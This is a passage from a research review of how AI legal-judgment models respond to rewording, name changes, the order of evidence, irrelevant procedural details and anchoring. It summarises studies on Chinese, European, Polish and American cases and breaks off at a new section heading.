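The worst-case figure can be large even when the average is small. Suppose each paraphrase of a case independently has a 2% chance of flipping the verdict. A tester who tries one paraphrase will almost always see no change, but a lawyer who tries 30 has a 45% chance of finding at least one that flips it. The average is the relevant figure if a court clerk writes a neutral summary of every case, but the worst case is relevant if each party drafts its own statement of facts and can test versions on the system in private. Purushothama and colleagues worried about parties shopping for a favorable prompt for the same reason.

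Fluri and colleagues' targeted test falls between the two. It selected the most influential fact but not the most damaging wording of it, so it probably understates how often some paraphrase would succeed. *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (2023) describes a search that selects the words themselves. The procedure deletes each word of a case in turn and measures how far the model's score for its current verdict drops. If $M_y(X)$ is the score for verdict $y$ on text $X$, and deleting the word $w_i$ does not change the verdict, the word's importance is

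$$I_{w_i} = M_y(X) - M_y(X / w_i),$$

where $X / w_i$ is the text without that word. The procedure then replaces the most important words with synonyms, which it finds by comparing numerical representations of word meanings. The researchers added the altered cases to the training data to make the model harder to mislead. A search of this kind needs only the model's scores, while reading attention weights requires access to the inside of the model.

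The more intensive the search for rewordings that flip the verdict, the more carefully someone has to check the results. Replacing "theft" with "robbery" would count as a small change by many measures of word meaning, but robbery involves force or threats and is a more serious offence, so the verdict should change. A search for changed verdicts will tend to pick out such faulty synonyms. A random test can include them too, but is less likely to.

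Training may make models less sensitive to rewording. *Knowledge is Power* (2022) found that legal-BERT changed at least 14.4% of its judgments on human-rights cases after small edits to the wording. The researchers' modified models kept more than 99% of their judgments in both legal prediction tasks. Those figures cover only the kinds of edit the researchers tried, and a lawyer looking for a favorable wording could try others.

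### Rewording and newer language models

Legal-BERT is small by current standards, and the newer evidence concerns a different edit. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked five language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters whether a state had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. When they reworded the question but kept the facts and the article the same, between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model.

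| Model | Matched the Court | Changed when the question was reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.1% | 14.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.7% | 16.7% |

Each model was tested on at most 30 cases, so each percentage represents only four to seven changed verdicts. The 95% intervals, about 5% to 31% for the lowest figure and 12% to 41% for the highest, overlap too much to tell which model is steadiest. The study also used the same random seed throughout, so it is unknown how often verdicts would change if the same cases were run again unedited. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict about as rarely as the Qwen models, but its accuracy was no better than chance, since half of the sampled cases were violations.

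The researchers also replaced Article 8 with Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. This changes the legal question, so the right answer often changes too. The five models changed their verdicts in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, each more often than when the researchers only reworded the question. The models therefore responded to the legal question as well as to its phrasing, but a court would still find it hard to defend using a model that changes one verdict in seven because of phrasing.

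Evidence from outside law suggests that such effects are more than run-to-run variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that grade or compare texts, using 880 items and several wordings of each request. It compared each model's agreement with itself across wordings to its agreement across repeats of an identical request. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by 0.057 on the next most affected task. These were not legal tasks, but if the same held in law, wording would affect sentencing and damages more than yes-or-no verdicts.

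None of these newer tests reworded the facts of a case. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on irrelevant edits, but the scores they published for those edits come from cases where they inserted misleading text. The 2023 experiment is still the more direct evidence on reworded facts, but it used a much weaker model.

### Masking names

Changing a party's name without altering the legal meaning is easier than paraphrasing without altering it, because a name seldom affects that meaning. But replacing a federal agency with a private company, for example, could change which law applies. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme renamed the parties in their American appeals, they kept the names of states, countries and government agencies. A name that suggests a party's sex or ethnic origin also raises a separate question of discrimination. To measure only the effect of the name itself, a tester should replace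 it with one that suggests the same group.

Chalkidis and colleagues ran an early test of masking names to see whether models relied on information about nationality, gender or age. They used a name-recognition program to replace every name it found in the human-rights cases with a label, such as "LOCATION" for "Kharkiv". They then trained and tested the models again on the masked cases. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages the results. A perfect score is 100.

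| Model | Original names | Masked names |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| Hierarchical attention network | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 82.0 | 80.1 |

Masking names made little difference to three of the models but lowered the score of the most accurate one, hierarchical BERT, by about 2 points. Chalkidis and colleagues took this drop as a sign of bias. They suggested that the model, which could adjust its representations of words during training, had adapted them to the names in its training cases. Its scores varied by about 1 point between training runs, so the drop is small but probably real.

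The researchers retrained the models on masked text, so their experiment did not test invariance. A model that had relied heavily on names could learn to rely on something else and score almost as well. That score would show that names are unnecessary, but not that the original model ignored them. An overall score can also stay the same while many individual predictions change, if roughly as many improve as get worse. To measure invariance, the researchers would have had to keep the original model, change the names only in the test cases, and count how many predictions changed.

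### Swapping names

In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) kept the model the same and changed only the text of the questions. The questions came from CaseHOLD, which uses passages of American judicial opinions that cite an earlier case. The statement of what the earlier court held is removed after the citation, and the model must choose the correct holding from five options. Models may have seen the published opinions in training, and a familiar case name could remind them of the answer. Arvin therefore had GPT-4o-mini replace the case names and citations in all 5,314 questions with invented ones.

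GPT-4o's macro F1 hardly changed after the swap, falling from 0.744 to 0.728 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Arvin took this as some reassurance that the model was not relying on memory. But about 640 of its answers (12%) changed. If accuracy fell by about as much as F1, the model lost only about 85 correct answers overall, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. For a person whose case is decided by such a model, the changed answers matter more than the steady average.

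It is unclear how many of those changes the names caused, because GPT-4o's answers vary between identical runs even at temperature 0, which Arvin used. That variation may be smaller here, because CaseHOLD questions are probably easier than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's contested appeals. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to alter dates, page numbers and jurisdictions. In the published example, a decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit became one of the Ninth Circuit, in a series of reports that covers state courts. In a real dispute, whether a judge has to follow a precedent can depend on which court decided it.

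Sadhu and colleagues made a narrower change to 30 CaseHOLD questions, replacing only the name of the cited case with the placeholder "Doe v. Roe". Their program found a name to replace in 24 of the questions. The chosen holding changed in 0% to 21.7% of these, depending on the model, which means no more than about five changed answers for any model. Arvin had found stable answers reassuring, but Sadhu and colleagues were testing whether a model's answer depends on the cited authority, so they saw a low figure as a possible warning sign. Both readings are reasonable, because the name of a precedent can be legally relevant in a way that a defendant's name is not. A lawyer who recognises the case knows what it held. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the rest of the passage may contain enough information to choose the right holding without the name.

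CaseHOLD is therefore better evidence of how models react to the names of precedents than to the names of the parties in the case being decided. General tests cannot show how party names affect verdicts either. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) masked names in a range of standard benchmarks and found that the effect depended on the task. RGB and MuSR both have long texts with many names, but scores fell substantially only on RGB. A court would have to test its own kind of case, changing the parties' names consistently throughout each file and trying several replacements.

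## Does the order of the evidence change the verdict?

Language models can rate a defendant as guiltier when a file ends with the incriminating evidence than when it begins with it. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, found this *recency effect* in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using six simplified real Polish criminal cases. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, had already found it in Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people who read the same cases. Both experiments measured ratings of guilt, so they do not show how many verdicts would change.

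### Six cases, each told in two orders

Each of the six cases has an introduction with the charge, one part that suggests guilt and one that suggests innocence. In one case, Mateusz S. is charged with possessing amphetamine. In the incriminating part, police find a powder on him, a field test indicates amphetamine, and he confesses to buying it. In the exonerating part, a laboratory tests the powder and finds substances that were not on the list of controlled drugs. The model rated the probability that the defendant committed the crime from 1 ("definitely innocent") to 10 ("definitely guilty") and had to answer with only the number.

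Bessis and colleagues varied the order of the two parts and the rating procedure. In roughly half of the trials, the model gave one rating at the end. In the rest, it also gave a preliminary rating after the first part. Two orders, two procedures and six cases make 24 combinations. Each model completed 720 trials under each of four sets of instructions, or about 30 per combination. Every trial was a new session. Repeating the trials averages out much of the run-to-run variation, which is necessary because the researchers left the temperature at its default of 1.

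### When is the order irrelevant?

A reordered file must still make clear when things happened, as the theft file did by keeping its dates. It must also make clear when a witness made each statement, because a witness who accuses someone and later withdraws the accusation has given different evidence from one who first denies everything and then accuses.

The two-block design mostly avoids the problem. The introduction always comes first, and the two parts after it swap places without any changes to their sentences. Each part makes sense on its own, and the reader can still work out the chronology. For example, whichever part comes first, the reader can infer that the laboratory tested Mateusz S.'s powder after the police seized it.

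In one case, reordering the evidence comes close to changing its meaning. Tomasz K., a minor, tells police that he bought cannabis from Jakub P., and withdraws the claim in the exonerating part. If that part comes first, the phrase "questioned again" is almost the only sign that the withdrawal came later. A reader who missed it might think that the witness ended by accusing Jakub P. This ambiguity is unlikely to explain the general result, because people showed a larger order effect on three of the other cases.

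If the order carries no information, probability theory requires the same conclusion either way. For two pieces of evidence $E_1$ and $E_2$, the odds of guilt $G$ against innocence $I$ are

$$\frac{P(G \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(I \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid G)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid I)}.$$

The last factor contains only the probability of finding both pieces of evidence together, which does not depend on which one the reader sees first. The order in this experiment was random, so it carried no information about guilt. In ordinary writing, position often does carry information, and Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may reflect the tendency of later statements to update or conclude earlier ones. Reading with that expectation might be sensible for a series of news reports.

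### How large was the effect?

The table gives the average final ratings under the baseline instructions, along with those of the human participants.

| Reader | Procedure | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Preliminary and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
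| GPT-5.2 | Preliminary and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | One rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Preliminary and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Across both procedures, the order moved GPT-4o's ratings by about 1.5 points, people's by 1.3 and GPT-5.2's by 0.4. The cases differed widely in how guilty the defendant looked and were not spread evenly across the groups, so the mix of cases alone could produce a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 in the table. But the researchers adjusted for the case in their statistical analysis and still found a clear order effect in GPT-5.2 (p < 0.001). None of three alternative sets of instructions removed the effect from either model.

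Bessis and colleagues repeated the baseline at a temperature of 0.2 to check whether randomness in the models' answers caused the biases. The average ratings for the 24 combinations at the two temperatures had a correlation of 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2, and they concluded that randomness did not drive the biases. This is convincing for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5.2, because the large differences between the six cases dominate the correlation. A rough calculation from the study's statistics suggests that if order and procedure had stopped mattering at the lower temperature, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.91 for GPT-4o but would still have been about 0.99 for GPT-5.2. The check therefore could not have shown whether GPT-5.2's order effect had disappeared.

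The design also cannot separate the effect of the order of the evidence from the effect of its closeness to the question, since whatever comes last is also closest to the question. Bessis and colleagues suggest adding filler text to tell the two apart. If closeness to the question is the cause, changing the prompt's layout might reduce the effect.

### Are judges any steadier?

Wojciechowski and colleagues recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people with no legal background. The participants read the cases on paper when and where they chose, so the researchers could not confirm that everyone read the parts in the intended order. But the order effect reappeared when 52 psychology students read the same cases under supervision.

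The order of the evidence shifted ratings by 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for defence lawyers and 0.21 for lay people, on a scale where 1 is the whole range from "definitely innocent" to "definitely guilty". The differences between these groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the study had so few prosecutors and defence lawyers that it could easily have missed a real one. GPT-4o's ratings shifted by about 0.17 and GPT-5.2's by about 0.05, so GPT-5.2 was steadier than the judges on these cases.

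These figures probably overstate the effect in an ordinary case file. Wojciechowski and colleagues chose cases where order effects were plausible, and real files rarely divide neatly into a guilty half and an innocent half. The effect in people also varied by case. It was largest, at 0.29, for Mateusz S., whose confession and laboratory result contradict each other. It was zero in a case about a stolen phone, where the two parts disagreed mainly about whether there had been one thief or two.

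Bessis and colleagues warn that a single system used in many courts could amplify a consistent bias. Judges already tend to err in the same direction, so consistency alone doesn't make the AI worse. But a lawyer with a copy of the model could test different orders of the evidence, as well as different wordings, and use the most favorable.

### What a preliminary rating does

Asking for a preliminary rating increased the order effect in the two models and in people (last column of the table). The size of the increase did not differ significantly among the three (p = 0.35). The effect on the overall level of the ratings did differ between the models and people.

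Giving a preliminary rating moved people's final rating further towards the evidence they had read last. The final rating fell by 0.54 when the exonerating part came last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating part did. Wojciechowski and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics, in which answering a question changes a person's state of mind.

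GPT-4o's final guilt ratings rose in both orders, by 0.70 when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. Simply asking the model twice made it rate defendants as guiltier. GPT-5.2's ratings rose by 0.33 when the incriminating part came last and hardly changed when the exonerating part did.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier answer. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites some support from outside law, an experiment in which language models used as graders anchored on an earlier score for the same item. But anchoring can't fully explain GPT-4o's ratings. A model that has just read the exonerating part should give a low preliminary rating, and anchoring on it would pull the final rating down. Instead, GPT-4o's final rating rose most in that situation. Bessis and colleagues did not test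 whether the extra step alone is enough to raise the ratings, which they could have done by replacing the preliminary rating with a question unrelated to guilt.

### From ratings to outcomes

In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case. They found that later evidence influenced the students' ratings of guilt more than earlier evidence, but the order did not affect how many of them convicted. In an experiment by Enescu and Kuhn, however, judges convicted significantly less often when a defence eyewitness came last.

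How people work through the evidence may explain part of this disagreement. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave participants four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Those who judged guilt after every piece gave an average probability of 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did, and their verdicts also changed with the order. Participants who judged each side's evidence as a set showed no significant order effect. In a second experiment, people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole. The average was 61% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 55% when the defence's did. That difference is not significant, but with 93 participants the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point effect in the opposite direction to a 15-point recency effect, about the size Wojciechowski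 and colleagues found.

In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of evidence changes the outcomes AI models predict. They gave six models the plaintiff's claims and a list of each side's evidence from Chinese civil cases. The models first predicted which facts the court would find, then whether it would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. For cases in which both sides had submitted evidence, the researchers compared predictions made with the plaintiff's evidence last and with the defendant's last.

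Liu and colleagues conclude that the six models they tested favor the party whose evidence comes last, but almost all of the average effect comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 1.8% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 18.4% when the defendant's did. Plaintiffs actually lost completely in 17.2% of cases. Averaged over all six models, predicted losses rose from 6.0% to 8.8%. The rate changed by less than one percentage point in each of the other five models, and in two of them it fell.

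GPT-4o predicted about the same number of losses in both orders, but its accuracy was 42.2% when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 48.8% when the defendant's did, so at least one prediction in 16 must have changed. Some of those changes may be run-to-run variation, because Liu and colleagues do not report how often predictions change when the same prompt is run again. Suttle and Lillis found that AI judges' rulings can also change when the parties and their arguments swap places.

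### Triage before a full decision

The procedure with a preliminary rating resembles a workflow in which a system first screens a file and later decides the case with more evidence. In Polish courts, the judge already reads a file prepared by the prosecutor before the trial, and Wojciechowski and colleagues think this probably creates an initial impression of guilt. If an AI adjudicator gave a preliminary rating at that point, both the rating and the later arrival of the defence evidence could affect the outcome. On the same evidence, GPT-4o's average rating ranged from 3.54 to 6.04 depending only on the order and the procedure, while GPT-5.2's ranged from 4.75 to 5.35.

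Such a shift matters most near a cut-off. Suppose a prosecutor's office pursues every file that GPT-4o rates at 5 or above. If the model would rate a defendant at 4 when the exonerating part comes last, it could easily rate the same defendant at 5 or above when the incriminating part comes last. The defendant might then face a full trial because of the order in which a clerk assembled the file.

A court could make the full decision in a new session that does not contain the preliminary rating. For GPT-4o, this would remove the general rise in ratings and reduce the order effect from 1.80 points to 1.23. Starting a new session for each case would also prevent one case from influencing the next. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* cites work in which models gave documents lower relevance scores after seeing highly relevant ones.

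To deal with the order effect itself, the court could run the file in both orders and average the ratings. If $f(A, B)$ is the rating when part $A$ comes before part $B$, the average

$$\bar f = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(A, B) + f(B, A)\right]$$

is the same whichever part the clerk puts first, apart from run-to-run variation. This works for two blocks, but ten separate exhibits have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the court would have to sample some of them at random and leave out any that obscure the chronology. Averaging also hides useful information. If the system would convict in one order and acquit in the other, the evidence is too finely balanced for the system to decide reliably, and a human judge should see both results.

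## Do immaterial details change the verdict or the sentence?

Immaterial details change the sentences that language models give. In a test on Chinese criminal cases, at least 10 of 15 models gave longer sentences when the case file listed a high court as hearing the case instead of a primary court, the lowest level. The average increase was 10% at most. Irrelevant facts had a much larger effect in American bankruptcy problems, where OpenAI's o3 model went from solving most problems to solving very few.

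### Procedural details in Chinese criminal cases

For the Chinese test in *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 1,100 real judgments. They drew up 65 *labels*, details that should not affect the sentence, such as the level of the court, the season of the crime or the judge's religion. Each label has two or more possible values, 161 in all, and combining every judgment with every value gives 177,100 case files. Two versions of the same judgment differ in one sentence of text, such as whether the defendant has a private or public lawyer.

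Each model was prompted to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to assume that any sentencing factor missing from the file, such as remorse, did not exist. It had to return the crime, the type of sentence and its length in months, without explanation.

The researchers excluded some cases where a label was relevant to the crime. For example, they did not test the defendant's occupation in cases of official corruption, because holding public office is part of those offences. A weakness of the design is that the added sentence could contradict something else in the case file. The prompt told the models to follow the added sentence when that happened, but the contradiction may still have changed some answers.

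Hu and colleagues measured three things. *Inconsistency* is a flip rate for sentences. If $p_l$ is the share of judgments in which the model's sentence changes when the value of label $l$ changes, and $w_l$ is the number of usable judgments for that label, then

$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{\sum_l w_l\, p_l}{\sum_l w_l}.$$

This figure does not show whether the changes favor anyone. *Bias*, the second measure, is a tendency for sentences to move in one direction. For each label, the researchers fitted the equation

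$$\ln(\text{months}_{ij} + 1) = \gamma + \alpha_j + \beta_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\text{months}_{ij}$ is the prison term in version $j$ of judgment $i$. The term $\beta_i$ absorbs everything peculiar to the judgment, such as the seriousness of the crime, so $\alpha_j$ reflects only the label. A value of 0.05 for $\alpha_j$ means that sentences were about 5% longer than under the label's reference value.

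With so many labels, some will appear to matter by luck. Of the 161 values, 65 are reference values, which leaves 96 comparisons, and about ten of these would pass a 10% significance test by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely chance alone was to produce as many significant results as each model had.

*Imbalanced inaccuracy*, the third measure, uses the same equation but replaces the left-hand side with the gap in months between the model's sentence and the real one. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because it is off by 50 months for both. The human judge's sentence counts as correct under this measure, so it is better suited to legal judgment prediction than to an AI adjudicator.

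### How much the sentences changed

At temperature 0, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17%. Hu and colleagues report an average of around 18%, but the 15 results average 21% because two models were extremely unstable. These figures include run-to-run variation, so the labels may not have caused all of the changes.

More randomness increases measured inconsistency but reduces measured bias. When the temperature was raised from 0 to 1, the inconsistency of Microsoft's Phi 4 rose from 17% to 77%, while the number of labels with a significant effect fell from 39 to 12. Random changes lengthen some sentences and shorten others, so they largely cancel out in the average, but they make a small shift in one direction harder to detect. Phi 4 was probably no fairer at the higher temperature, though a court that saw only the shorter list of biased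 labels might think it was.

At temperature 0, each model had between 12 and 39 labels with a significant effect. For every model except LFM 40B, the least consistent of the 15, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Labels that describe people, such as their wealth or sexual orientation, produced more bias than other labels, but several procedural details also had effects. The table shows how some of these details changed the average sentence at temperature 0. The counts cover effects significant at the 10% level, and each count is a minimum.

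| Detail in the file | Models affected, of 15 | Change in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| High court instead of primary court | 10 | 2% to 10% longer |
| Restrictions on the defendant's freedom before trial | 7 | 2% to 10% longer |
| Court in a rural area instead of an urban one | 5 | 2% to 4% shorter |
| Trial broadcast online | 4 | 2% to 9% longer |
| Defendant asked for a judge to be replaced | 4 | 3% to 9% shorter |
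| Trial open to the public | 3 | 1% to 5% longer |
| Court-appointed lawyer instead of a private one | 1 | 2% shorter |

In each row, one or two of the 15 models would show a significant effect by chance alone. The lawyer result is therefore no evidence that models treat defendants with appointed lawyers differently, and the evidence on open trials is weak. The evidence on court level is stronger, because ten models reacted to it and all ten gave longer sentences. But when Hu and colleagues moved the crime from the city to the countryside, GLM-4 gave shorter sentences and Phi 4 gave longer ones.

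A likely reason for the effect of court level is that higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model trained on court records may associate them with long sentences. This association could help a model predict a Chinese court's decision, since the court's level may reflect something the summary of the facts leaves out, but an AI adjudicator should give it no weight. Pretrial restrictions may work in the same way, because they suggest that officials considered the defendant dangerous or the case serious.

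Hu and colleagues also found that the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones tended to have more biased labels. They read this as a sign that models learn courts' biases along with their sentencing habits. Noise could also produce some of this pattern, because a very erratic model such as LFM 40B will be inaccurate and its bias will be hard to detect.

An increase of 2% to 10% adds between one and four months to a three-year sentence. But these are averages, and most sentences did not change. GLM-4's sentences were about 7% longer in a high court, and its inconsistency was 14%, meaning that the average label changed 14% of its sentences. If court level also changed 14%, the changed sentences must have become about 60% longer on average. Court level may have changed more of them, in which case the average change was smaller.

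These effects came on top of much larger errors. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, so their general inaccuracy would put a defendant at more risk than the level of the court would. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, and the newest dates from January 2025. Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer models were fairer, but the oldest model was only a year older than the newest, which is too short a span to say much about the systems of 2026.

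### Irrelevant assets in bankruptcy cases

Hu and colleagues could count changes but not mistakes, because Chinese sentencing has no answer key. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues avoided this in *OpenExempt* (2026) by generating legal problems whose correct answers a computer can calculate.

The problems concern American bankruptcy. People who file may protect some of their property from creditors under laws called exemptions. Each exemption covers a type of property, often up to a fixed amount. For example, one protects up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. Each state has its own list of exemptions, and which list applies depends on where the person lived during the 730 days before filing. Several assets may qualify for the same exemption, so the lawyer has to find the combination that leaves the least property unprotected.

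Servantez and colleagues translated federal exemption law and the laws of five states into a form a program can apply, and labelled more than 500 assets by hand with the exemptions that cover each one. To make a problem, the program draws a filing date, a marital status, an address history and a set of assets, then turns them into a story using sentence templates that a legal professional has checked. Another program searches the lawful combinations of exemptions and finds the best result. The researchers left out rules with subjective standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", because these would have made the answers debatable.

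The program can add two kinds of immaterial details to the story, irrelevant facts and opinions. In a published example of irrelevant facts, a woman spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course while her household is living in Wisconsin, and the file includes an $8,150 savings account in the debtor's name that really belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. The trip does not change where she lives, and creditors have no claim to the nephew's money. The opinions are statements about an asset or an exemption that have no legal force.

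A sentence about court level has no bearing on the facts of the crime, but a reader needs some legal knowledge to see that the nephew's account does not count. A model that lets the account affect its judgment therefore makes an error in legal analysis, as well as responding to an irrelevant change.

The researchers tested 13 models on five tasks of increasing difficulty, from identifying which exemption laws apply to writing a full plan that protects as much property as possible. The table gives scores on the full plan for eight of the models, where 1 is a perfect score.

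| Model | No additions | Irrelevant facts | Opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.870 | 0.639 | 0.758 | 0.701 |
| GPT-5 | 0.844 | 0.529 | 0.742 | 0.450 |
| o3 | 0.876 | 0.148 | 0.765 | 0.182 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.817 | 0.507 | 0.742 | 0.291 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.817 | 0.621 | 0.718 | 0.582 |
| o4-mini | 0.734 | 0.400 | 0.621 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.611 | 0.305 | 0.450 | 0.347 |
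| GPT-4.1 | 0.601 | 0.462 | 0.246 | 0.165 |

The other five models scored between 0.276 and 0.507 without additions and at most 0.214 when irrelevant facts were added. Google's Gemma 3 fell from 0.400 to zero.

The scores are F1 scores, which understate the decline in performance. Every score in the table equals $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is a whole number of hundredths. F1 takes this value when precision is perfect and recall is $p$. Each condition had 100 problems, so $p$ is presumably the share of problems solved. On that reading, irrelevant facts reduced the number that o3 solved from 78 to 8, GPT-5 from 73 to 36, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77 to 47. These drops are too large to be run-to-run variation, but smaller differences can be, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's slightly better result with both kinds of addition than with irrelevant facts alone.

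On the four simpler tasks, irrelevant facts lowered the scores of the three strongest models (GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) only slightly. When GPT-5 only had to calculate the total value left unprotected, its score fell from 0.862 to 0.850. All six models that the researchers class as reasoning models became slightly better at identifying which laws applied. Servantez and colleagues suggest that extra material may prompt more careful analysis in simple problems but causes errors in complex ones.

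The scoring may explain part of this contrast. A model that wrongly counts the nephew's account and then exempts all of it could still calculate the correct unprotected total. The mistake would show up only in the full plan, which lists the exemption claimed for each asset. The models may therefore have already been making this mistake in the simpler task. A lawyer who filed a plan with this mistake would be claiming an exemption for property that the client doesn't own.

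Irrelevant facts usually harmed the reasoning models' full plans more than opinions did, but opinions did more harm to GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering. Opinions also hurt some models on simpler tasks. They reduced DeepSeek-R1's score for matching assets to exemptions from 0.755 to 0.533, while irrelevant facts barely affected it. GPT-5 and o3 scored slightly higher on that task with opinions than without.

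These results come from one narrow field of law, and the prompts included the statutes. They are probably a better guide to how models handle complicated calculations under fixed rules than to how they would weigh evidence in a trial.

### Misleading legal material

An opinion in the file might be more persuasive if it used legal language. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, tested this on Chinese criminal cases. They built about 19,000 questions from two existing collections of cases. Each question gave the facts of a case and four possible charges, one correct and three that legal professionals easily confuse with it.

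They then added or changed material that should not mislead a competent lawyer. They did so at each of three stages of a legal argument: the rule, the facts and the conclusion that follows from them. The facts that determined the right charge stayed the same throughout. To measure the damage, the researchers compared accuracy before and after the change using the *performance drop ratio*,

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy before the change}}.$$

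A ratio of 0.2 means that a model's number of correct answers fell by a fifth. Because gains offset losses, the ratio can hide individual changes, as the average scores in the tests on names can.

The study covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, three smaller open models and Farui, a model built for legal work. None was robust, and material that bore directly on the conclusion substantially affected which charge they chose. Misleading material did the least harm in the middle of the prompt, which fits the wider finding that models use information there less. These models are old, and GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than GPT-5 or o3, which matched assets to exemptions equally well whether or not the file contained opinions.

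The researchers treat a defendant's past crimes as immaterial. This is right for choosing a charge but could be wrong for sentencing, since Chinese law punishes some repeat offenders more severely.

### A number with no legal force

None of these three studies tested whether suggesting a prison term changes the sentence a model gives. In human sentencing, this is one of the best-known effects of an immaterial detail. Psychologists call it *anchoring*, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move towards a number they have just considered.

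Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, gave German legal professionals written cases and a number that should not have affected their sentences. In one experiment, participants imagined a journalist asking whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year, or, for others, three years. Those who heard three years gave about 33 months on average, compared with about 25 for those who heard one year. In a shoplifting case, the researchers told participants that the prosecutor's demand had been chosen at random. Participants gave an average of about six months when the demand was nine months, and about four when it was three. The effect persisted when participants produced the number themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either three or nine.

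The size of such an effect is easier to compare across experiments as a ratio,

$$A = \frac{S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}},$$

where $a$ is the number suggested and $S$ is the average sentence that follows. A judge who ignored the number would have a ratio of 0, and one who simply adopted it would have a ratio of 1. In the journalist experiment, the numbers were 24 months apart and the sentences 8, so the ratio was one third. It was about the same for the random demand and somewhat higher for the dice. In relative terms, the higher number lengthened sentences by between 30% and 50%, several times the effect of court level on the models. But each experiment had fewer than 60 participants, and the cases left wide discretion, which makes anchoring easier.

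There is some reason to expect models to anchor too. Statements about the conclusion misled the models in *J&H*, and models used as graders anchored on a previous score in the non-legal experiment mentioned earlier. Neither result shows how far a suggested term would move a sentence, or whether it would affect a strong model.

A direct test would need few runs. The tester could take a case file that allows a wide range of lawful sentences and add a line in which a journalist mentions three months in one version and nine in another. A third version, in which the journalist mentions no number, would show whether the interruption alone has an effect. Suppose a model's sentences for the same file vary between runs with a standard deviation of two months. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 months, so a single case would be enough to detect a shift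 of two months, as in the shoplifting experiment. The tester should avoid the original shoplifting case and the dice, because those experiments are famous and descriptions of them may be in the model's training data.

Unlike a journalist's question, a prosecutor's demand sometimes has legal weight. A German court must hear the prosecutor's closing argument, but in an ordinary trial it is free to impose a different sentence. Under Article 201 of China's Criminal Procedure Law, when a defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment, the court should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommended sentence, with exceptions such as a clearly inappropriate recommendation. In US federal courts, the prosecution and defence can agree on a specific sentence as part of a guilty plea, and that sentence is binding if the judge accepts the agreement. In China and the US, then, changing the recommended or agreed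 sentence can be a material edit, and a model that ignored it would be wrong.

A tester who wants an irrelevant edit should therefore attribute the number to someone with no role in the case, or state that it was chosen at random. When the demand is legally relevant, the better check is monotonicity, meaning that a higher demand should not normally lead to a shorter sentence. This rule has an exception in China, where a court may reject an excessive recommendation and impose a shorter sentence than it would have accepted from a more moderate prosecutor.

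## Are AI judges swayed by a sympathetic party?

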